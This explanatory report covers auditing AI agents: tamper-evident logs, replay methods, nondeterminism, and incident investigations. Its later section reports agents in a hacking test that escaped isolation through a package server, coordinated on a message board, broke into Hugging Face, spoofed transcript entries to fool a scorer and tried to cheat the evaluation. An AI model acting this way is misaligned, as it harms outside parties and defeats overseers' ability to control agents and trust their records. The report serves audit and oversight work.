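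The second tool, Aegis, sits between the model and its tools. It checks each tool call against rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so a customer wouldn't notice the delay unless the tool call had to wait for an employee. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. It records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

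The third tool lets an auditor estimate which agent wrote which passage of a shared text, even if all the logs are missing. As the agents write, it slightly shifts their word choices in patterns that depend on a secret key, which the auditor later uses to make the estimate. With four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly.

When Nian and colleagues removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution scored 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, so the result would be unimpressive if it were a simple hit rate. The other methods scored far below that range, which suggests a stricter measure, but the researchers leave the details to a separate paper.

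This method would be little help with the refund. Somebody has to build it into the text generation beforehand, and the shop can't do that with a model that runs on the AI company's servers. It also can't recover a missing approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only open-source projects and have not fully audited a deployed system. Their strongest result is the delay measurement, because it makes slowing the agent down a poor excuse for not recording.

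### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a short form that developers would publish with an agent. It has one question for each condition and a sixth about missing logs. For the shop's agent, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Invented answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments and results; no automatic retrieval |
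| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Completed calls; no rejected attempts or approvals |
| Which rules can a program check? | The 500-euro limit; not the approval rule |
| How far back does responsibility go? | To the agent and the session; not to the author of a document or note |
| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing; the vendor can edit it |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The shop asks the payment company and the customer |

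A component list for the same system would have "logging: yes". The card requires more specific answers, and three of the six would probably worry a buyer. Like a component list, the card depends on honest answers, and Nian and colleagues present no test of whether it changes what developers disclose or build. They suggest the agent's software could fill in part of the card automatically from its configuration, which would at least prevent careless mistakes.

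### Edited logs and missing entries

The weakest kind of log is an ordinary file or database table that its owner can change at will. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log goes further, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h₁ = H( h₀, entry 1 )
h₂ = H( h₁, entry 2 )
h₃ = H( h₂, entry 3 )
```

If someone changes the amount in entry 1 from 480 to 48 euros, h₁ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. Anyone with the file can check this without a password or the vendor's help.

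Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package that keeps such a log inside an agent. Its developer, Brian Kuan, designed it for vendors whose customers ask what an agent did with their data. The log has one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. An unbroken hash chain shows that nobody has edited or reordered the entries since the package wrote them, but it can't show that the log is complete. A vendor could delete Tuesday's entries and recalculate the hashes, leaving a shorter log that is still consistent.

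The vendor could also edit an entry and recalculate everything after it, so the chain proves the log is unedited only if someone outside the vendor's control has kept a later hash. Halo-record addresses this with a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

Suppose the witness notes on Tuesday evening that the log has 1,412 entries and that the last hash begins with 9c4e. On Wednesday the vendor removes the 12 entries about the refund and recalculates the chain, which leaves 1,400 entries. If the vendor adds 12 harmless entries to restore the count, the hash of entry 1,412 will no longer begin with 9c4e. Even months later, when the log has grown to 50,000 entries, an auditor can recalculate the hashes up to entry 1,412 and compare the result with the witness's note.

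The witness can't detect an entry that the vendor deleted between two visits, or one that was never written. A harness that isn't programmed to log automatic retrieval will still produce an unbroken chain, but the retrieval won't be in it. Recording can also fail. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents an open-source recorder that by default lets the agent continue if the recorder has an error. This is sensible for most work, since a logging fault shouldn't stop a customer from getting an answer. For payments, the shop might prefer a harness that doesn't pay until it has written the entry.

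The best way to check that an agent's log is complete is to compare it with an independent record of the same events. The payment company keeps its own record of every refund, so an auditor can look for refunds missing from the agent's log. There is no independent record of retrieval and memory events.

A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the log. But a vendor that holds the signing key can sign an altered log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore combines the signature with an append-only log and a timestamp from an outside authority, and his software can report a record as intact but not trusted. These measures don't work retroactively. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log can't establish that nobody changed it before it was signed.

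Kuan hopes to fund his project by running a witness service, so he has a financial interest in the argument for witnesses. The argument is still correct, and a customer can choose a different witness. A witness that the vendor runs would give the customer no additional assurance.

### Replay, re-execution and statistical reproduction

Once the auditor has a trustworthy record, there are three ways to use it to reproduce the run.

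| Method | What happens | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Software steps through the run with the recorded outputs of the model and tools | How did the harness handle these outputs, and would a new check have stopped the payment? | Whether the model would produce the same outputs again |
| Re-execution | The system runs again with new model calls | Can this result still happen under these conditions? | How often it happens |
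| Statistical reproduction | The system runs many times under fixed conditions, and the auditor compares rates | How often does the agent pay wrongly, and does a different version do so less often? | Why it paid on that particular Tuesday |

"Replay" has no single meaning. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses it to mean running an agent again, but others use it differently, so a buyer whose vendor promises replay should ask whether the model produces new outputs during a replay.

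*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that replays runs using recorded model outputs. The system hashes each complete request to the model, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions, and stores the response under that hash. During replay, it looks up the hash and returns the stored response without calling the model. In *PACE* (2026), a replay succeeds only if every deterministic part of the run matches the record. PACE also has a mode that makes new model calls and labels the results as a non-deterministic replication.

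Replay stops being informative when a change leads the agent to make a request that wasn't recorded. If the shop replays the refund with the current policy instead of the old one, the request has a different hash, so no stored response matches it. NovaFabric's replay with recorded responses ends with an error after any such divergence. That is safer than returning the nearest old response, which would make it look as though the model had read the new policy and paid the refund anyway.

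*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that uses recorded outputs to restore the exact state before a chosen step, changes one thing there and runs the model again from that point. The shop could use this to compare the old policy with the current one by running the model a hundred times under each, starting just before the payment.

New runs need to happen in a test copy of the system. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, warn that repeating a tool call may duplicate its external effect. An auditor who repeated the refund on the live system could pay the customer another 480 euros.

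### Why identical requests lead to different runs

The most obvious cause of differences between runs is random sampling by the model. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and many services set it to 1.0 by default. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same input, so all variation came from the models.

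The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity of the arguments they gave those tools was only 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 for deliberately vague tasks. Fewer than 5 percent of the final replies matched word for word, so an auditor who re-executes a run and gets a differently worded reply learns almost nothing from the difference.

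Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether a task succeeded. That may be true of search terms and the wording of emails, but a refund tool's arguments include the amount and the account, where variation could matter. He also found that 60 percent of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so there were few later steps where differences could begin.

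Identical requests often give different responses even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24 percent of repeated runs with GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs, compared with 9 percent for a small Llama model.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the sum. With rounding to three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, such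 a difference can change which one the model chooses. The refund agent's decision could therefore depend on how busy the AI company's servers were at that moment.

Someone who controls the server can solve this problem. Thinking Machines Lab published software that makes the calculation independent of batch size, and demonstrated it with the model Qwen3-8B. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs without such software and identical outputs with it, with about 34 percent overhead. Morph sells a code-editing service, so its page is weaker evidence than a research paper. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model also repeats its output exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. The shop has neither option, because its model runs on the AI company's servers.

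Small differences grow over a long run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second looked through a whole directory and solved the task.

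The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical evaluations. Setting the temperature to 0 did not shrink this spread, and it reduced the share one model solved from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in the same harness. An auditor who uses temperature 0 to make a run repeatable may therefore be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one that paid the refund.

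Other systems vary less. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of a memory system six times at temperature 0 and got between 1,199 and 1,212 correct answers out of 1,540. *ContractBench* (2026) fixed the model version and used a simulated clock. Most of its results were identical in all three runs, and eight of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation. A single case may be less likely to repeat when the decision is close. An agent will probably refuse a refund requested on day 300 in every run, but its decision may vary for one requested on day 45 when two policies conflict.

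### What has to match

An agent can make the same decision in repeated runs but use different sequences of tools. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents that handled invented compliance alerts and data errors. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent made the same decision in all three runs for 84 percent of data-error cases, but used the same sequence of tools in all three for only 26 percent.

In one case, a trade had a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but it called the tool for alerting a human only in the first. Comparing only the decisions would show perfect agreement. With another model, there were three cases where the agent used the same tools in the same order across runs but reached different decisions.

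If the recording software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's reply, it entered a default, and the logs don't distinguish defaults from real decisions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the software rather than the models. The software also logged a temperature of 0 for the Anthropic models, although the requests had not included a temperature. Anyone who re-executed those runs from the logs would have used the wrong setting. Khatchadourian recommends recording the settings actually sent as well as those requested.

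Comparisons of consistency also need the same number of runs per case. If an agent makes one decision 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, three runs will all agree 73 percent of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43 percent of the time. A vendor that tests each case three times will look more consistent than one that tests each case eight times, even if they sell the same agent.

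### Which model answered

Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that AI companies change their models, and how they route requests among them, without notice. Running the agent again a month later is therefore a new experiment. Without old results to compare against, the shop can't tell whether a different outcome is due to chance or to a new model.

A company might also serve paying customers a different model from the one it names, such as a smaller one from the same family, either deliberately or by mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. A model gives each possible reply a certain probability, and the auditor, who sees only the replies, has to infer which model produced them.

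This is especially difficult if the company substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single reply can reveal the substitution. Honest companies also use different settings, which changes how typical their replies look for the model they claim to use. *API-TAIL* separates the two cases by observing that a different setting shifts all replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that look unusual at any temperature. The test used 143,955 replies, including some from 26 honest services for two open models to check for false accusations.

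The auditor needs access to a model to calculate how unusual a reply is for it, which is possible for open models but usually not for closed ones. Even a successful test would reveal little about which model handled one particular refund. If the AI company sent 10 percent of requests to a cheaper model, a test might detect the practice across hundreds of replies, but the chance that the cheaper model had handled the coffee machine refund would still be only 10 percent.

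The AI company could include the exact version in every response and sign it, so that it could not later deny having named that version.

### Documents, memory and the date

The model's input may have changed too. By the time the customer complains, somebody may have removed the old policy, and the agent's memory may contain a new note, "refund paid on Tuesday", that wasn't there for the first run. If the second run writes notes too, a third run will start with different information again. Khatchadourian therefore recommends resetting the state between attempts.

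The date is easy to forget. If the auditor repeats the run three weeks later with the current date, the purchase is 66 days old instead of 45, too old for a refund even under the old sixty-day policy. The agent will probably refuse, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the problem has disappeared. ContractBench avoids this with a simulated clock.

Live websites are even harder to reproduce, because the agent's operator doesn't control them. If the agent had looked up the manufacturer's return conditions online, the operator could reliably reproduce that step only by saving the page as the agent received it.

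### Fifty steps and a hundred repeats

Suppose a run has 50 steps and each has a 98 percent chance of repeating exactly, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run repeats is

```
0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36
```

or about 36 percent. Almost two thirds of re-executions will therefore differ somewhere, even though the agent is very consistent at each step. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the same formula as an upper limit for agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. It recommends taking decisions away from the model where ordinary code can make them. If code handled 25 of the 50 steps, the chance of an exact repeat would rise to 60 percent. Raising the consistency of each step from 98 to 99 percent would have the same effect, but the shop can rewrite its own code more easily than it can change the AI company's model.

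An exact repeat is often unnecessary. *Agentic Security* compares the findings of two runs instead of their steps, dividing the number of findings that appear in both runs by the number of distinct findings across the two. For the refund agent, the relevant outcomes are whether it pays, how much, and to which account.

The second calculation concerns rare errors. After fixing the collection, the shop runs the agent 100 times on a late return, and it never pays. If the true rate of wrong payments is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when

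```
(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03
```

At 95 percent confidence, the agent may still pay wrongly in up to about 3 percent of cases. With 1,000 such requests a year, that would be 30 wrong refunds, or 14,400 euros at 480 euros each. If no run in the test produces a wrong payment, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. To lower it to 0.1 percent, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a wrong payment, and the result would still apply only to requests like those in the test.

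Small improvements also take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their benchmark typically requires nine complete evaluations of each agent, or 4,500 runs per agent with 500 tasks. Detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36 evaluations. If a vendor reports a 2-point improvement from one evaluation, the difference may be due to chance.

### What to save

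The minimum depends on what the record is for.

| Purpose | Minimum to save |
|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Tool calls, retrievals and memory reads and writes in order, with arguments, results, errors and retries |
| Check a rule | Every field the rule requires, with an explicit value if nothing happened |
| Show that nobody altered the record | A hash for each entry, and the number of entries and latest hash with an outside witness |
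| Replay | The model's and tools' exact outputs, each linked to its request; the harness release and settings |
| Re-execution | The exact model version and the settings sent; the prompt, tool definitions, documents, memory and date; test copies of the tools |
| Statistical reproduction | Everything for re-execution, the results of all runs including failed ones, and the rule for comparing them |

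One shop can store the model's complete input at every step on an ordinary disk. Suppose a conversation has 20 steps, the input starts at 20 kilobytes, and each step adds 5. Saving the complete input at every step takes 1,350 kilobytes, because the harness sends the earlier text again each time. Saving the starting input once and then only the additions takes 120. At 300 conversations a day, this comes to about 148 gigabytes a year for complete inputs, or 13 for additions only. A vendor with 5,000 such shops would need 740 or 66 terabytes a year, so it has a good reason to save only the additions. It would then need an extra full copy whenever the harness condensed the history.

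Privacy is a bigger obstacle. *Chronicle* (2026), a system for testing agents with recorded runs, notes that a recording copies prompts, the agent's state and tool arguments, which may include passwords or personal data. It removes sensitive values before saving anything and preserves the structure that the tests need. Halo-record stores only a hash and a redacted summary of the original arguments. Both approaches reduce the harm from a leak but limit re-execution, because hashes can't supply the missing text and a model that reads "[name removed]" may behave differently from one that read the name.

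Nian and colleagues suggest that selective recording could reduce the conflict, but they don't test whether the result is still good enough for an audit. The shop could keep the hash chain for every conversation and full recordings only for conversations that lead to a payment. It would then have no full recording of the earlier conversation that produced the false memory note. Conversations that change the memory therefore need full recordings too, and if the agent writes a note after every conversation, the shop would have to record all of them in full.

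Someone also has to read the record, and Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that the traces of complex agents are usually too long for human review. They also argue that a model's explanation of its own output does not reliably reflect how it produced that output. A sentence in the trace such as "I paid because the policy allows sixty days" is therefore only a hypothesis about why the agent paid. Length is less of a problem when the rules are precise. If the log has a field for approvals, a program can search a year of refunds in seconds for payments above 200 euros made without approval.

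## Incident reports: which component failed, and who could tell

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators had far more evidence than the shop would have for a wrong refund, including transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tens of thousands of messages the agents sent each other. Their accounts still differ on what the agents were looking for, and no single component explains the break-in.

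### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It intended to isolate the agents from each other and the internet, but they could install software from an internal package server, and they found ways to misuse that server to exchange messages and reach outside websites.

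The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

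Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but could not identify the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described an autonomous agent system and suggested that the harness came from security research. The company did not know which model the system used, but considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an openly available model without restrictions. Most of the agents in fact ran on a research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff had used.

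### What each investigator could see

| Investigator | Evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs; some agent logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base | The model's identity; the remaining agent logs |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, security alerts and the contents of its package server | Activity on other companies' systems |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning; a copy of the main message board | Parts of many transcripts; exact times; access to the research model |
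| Researchers at Parse and other organizations | More than 80,000 pieces of code and data that they decoded from public web links | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's internal records |
| An outside security firm | 510 files from two public repositories | All but a few hours of the attack |

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. An animated version, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the number as 17,613. The true number may be higher because, according to the timeline, the company retrieved only "some of the agent logs" from the outside server. The company's first notice had mentioned a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events, which readers could easily have taken for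 a complete record.

Even reading the logs was difficult, because the agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face deciphered most of them. It first tried to analyse the material with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers.

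SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes the security firm's catalogue. Its upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes, roughly 8 percent of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The catalogue contains the agents' tools and stolen files, largely intact, but only from activity that passed through those two repositories.

### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

OpenAI gave METR transcripts that it described as unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. But most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased recent history. Some transcripts also ended too early.

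To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, like the payment company's records and the refund agent's log.

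The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct those, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. For the refund agent, a missing time could make it impossible to tell whether an approval came before or after the payment.

Some entries were also false. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to disguise their tool calls. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain successful attempts. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command ran instead. A tamper-evident log would have preserved this false entry. METR found only small, obvious tests, but more skilful disguises would have been harder to find.

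The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough control over its systems to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much, because the attempts it saw had failed and they had little reason to try. But METR did not have the transcripts from those later days.

METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described a malicious code change without making clear that the agent that made it had been deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but was not confident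 that it would have detected them.

### Two explanations of the motive

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents had little need for stolen flags, because within hours of setting up the board they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected a second check that would disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. A stolen solution would not have helped with an impossible task either. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that the intended flaw can't be exploited in 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, and many agents were already confident that their target was one of these. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would contain clues about the scoring.

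OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated.

In both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR's explanation has better support because METR could read the agents' reasoning and messages, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from the commands the agents ran and the files they opened. Those files included five customer datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, which fits either explanation. But reasoning in a transcript is only partial evidence of what caused an action, and METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

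The same difference in evidence may explain why Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" while METR's report refers to hundreds of agents. From the outside server, Hugging Face saw one stream of commands. Only the message board showed how many agents were dividing up the work.

### Which component failed

| Component | What the reports found | Why it isn't a full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About 95 percent of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork | The other 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol and joined in too |
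| Instructions | Agents had to use the given flaw, which was impossible in many tasks | The instructions clearly ruled out other methods |
| Tools | The package server had security flaws, and agents shared a login for it | The agents still had to decide to misuse it |
| Permissions and filters | OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the test | METR thinks they would probably have blocked many actions, but did not test this |
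| Monitoring | Alerts in June and July did not lead to a lasting stop | Monitoring can limit an attack but doesn't start one |

The message board doesn't appear in the table because nobody had designed it. It worked as shared memory, since agents could leave information there for others that started days later. A component list for the test system could have accurately described the package server as a source of software and left the shared memory field empty.

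The components also influenced each other. OpenAI reports that the research model was being trained while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. The model's apparent failure in July may therefore stem partly from the package server's failure in May. METR's investigation did not cover training, so it can't show how much the model learned from that period.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. For example, OpenAI could give the research model only solvable tasks, or block the message board, and count how many agents still tried to reach the internet. METR could not run such an experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it leaves outsiders with only the records of a single episode.

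### Warnings before the break-in

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym and another message board; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the package server and shut it down |
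| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the companies discover the connection |
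| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these warnings as missed or not acted on. OpenAI partly accepts this criticism and writes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not see its importance when they dealt with the compromised server in early July.

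The two companies made the connection partly by luck. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the stolen credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. If AI companies shared the names and addresses of their test systems with each other's security teams, Hugging Face might have known several days earlier whom to call.

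Publishing the test system's components beforehand would probably not have prevented the attack. The most useful disclosure would have been internal, because the staff who saw message boards in May and June had information that the people restarting the tests on 7 July needed.

### Grok's instructions

Two explanations by xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, concern a much smaller part of the system. In May 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. About a day later, xAI announced that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing the system prompts on GitHub.

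In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code that prepares the bot's input, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours and had added outdated instructions that led Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

Anyone on X could see the replies in both cases, but only xAI could see the full input that produced them. Publishing the prompts after the first incident was an improvement because outsiders can now follow changes to the published text. But the published prompts can't reveal a fault like the one in July, in which the harness adds other text before the model reads it. To reveal one, xAI would have to disclose the input for particular replies, or at least a hash of it that outsiders could compare with the published version.

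xAI's explanation also doesn't provide enough evidence that the model played no part in the posts. The added instructions may have been necessary but not sufficient. The controlled experiments on models and harnesses suggest that another model might have followed the same instructions and still refused to praise Hitler. Removing the instructions was the right fix whether or not the model contributed.

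### Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Code users, complained that answers had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality to save computing power at busy times. Anthropic denied this in a September postmortem and blamed three faults in the systems that run its models.

One fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected under one percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults disrupted the choice of the next token and could, for example, put a Thai or Chinese character in the middle of an English answer.

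The faults were hard to find because they overlapped and affected different models and hardware types at different rates. Anthropic's regular tests did not catch them. Its privacy rules, which protected users from unnecessary surveillance, also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The engineers often had a complaint without the conversation it was about, which slowed the repair.

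A fault like this would be a sixth possible cause of the refund agent's wrong payment. The model's name and version would be correct, and the prompt, tools, documents and memory could all be unchanged. The shop would need a record of which type of server handled the request, which only the AI company could supply. A published component list would not have helped Claude's users, but an early notice that Anthropic was investigating a fault could have saved some of them from searching for mistakes in their own prompts and code.

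### The cases side by side

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component blamed | Several, including the model, the package server and missing filters | System prompt | Harness code that added old instructions | Servers that run the model |
| Who could see the effect | Hugging Face; OpenAI in part | Anyone on X | Anyone on X | Users |
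| Who could find the cause | OpenAI, with help from others | xAI | xAI | Anthropic |
| Known records | Transcripts, messages, server logs, public traces | Public replies; xAI's internal records | Public replies; xAI's internal records | Complaints; Anthropic's internal records |
| Time from start to public explanation | 12 days until OpenAI came forward, 48 until its full report | About a day | About five days | About six weeks |
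| Outside confirmation | Of many events, less of the causes | Of the replies | Of the replies | Of the symptoms |
| Disclosure that might have helped | Earlier warnings within OpenAI; names of test systems | A public history of the prompt | The exact input for each reply | The server type for each request; early notice of a fault |

(The 12 and 48 days run from 9 July, the date of the first action that Hugging Face recovered.)

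The speed of an explanation is a poor measure of its quality. xAI took only a day to explain its May 2025 incident, perhaps because a company that keeps old versions of a prompt can easily find what changed. But nobody outside the company could check the explanation, whereas the slower accounts of the Hugging Face attack let readers compare several sets of records.

### Who wrote the explanations

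In all four cases, the main explanation of the cause came from the company responsible for the system. Only the Hugging Face attack was investigated extensively by outsiders, and OpenAI set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the official period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the early message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including the role of training, could take weeks or months.

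OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

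Public traces provided the confirmation that depended least on OpenAI. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reconstructs parts of the attack from links the agents had created with a public link-shortening service. Three of its authors work at Parse, a start-up whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. Hugging Face confirmed that the decoded material matched its own evidence. It had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months and contained credentials the company had by then revoked.

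So even after a victim, a developer and two research organizations had investigated the attack, a large public record of it remained undiscovered. Less conspicuous failures are much less likely to be found. The attack on Hugging Face set off alarms at another company, Grok's replies appeared in public, and Claude has many users who could compare their experiences. An agent that wrongly refuses one refund in fifty may never attract attention, because each customer sees only her own case.

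These reports therefore can't provide a failure rate for any component. METR knows that about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, but this was a hacking test with many impossible tasks and no filters, so the proportion is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require a count of all runs and a way of finding failures that doesn't depend on complaints. The companies that run the agents could provide both, and a regulator or a large customer could ask for them.
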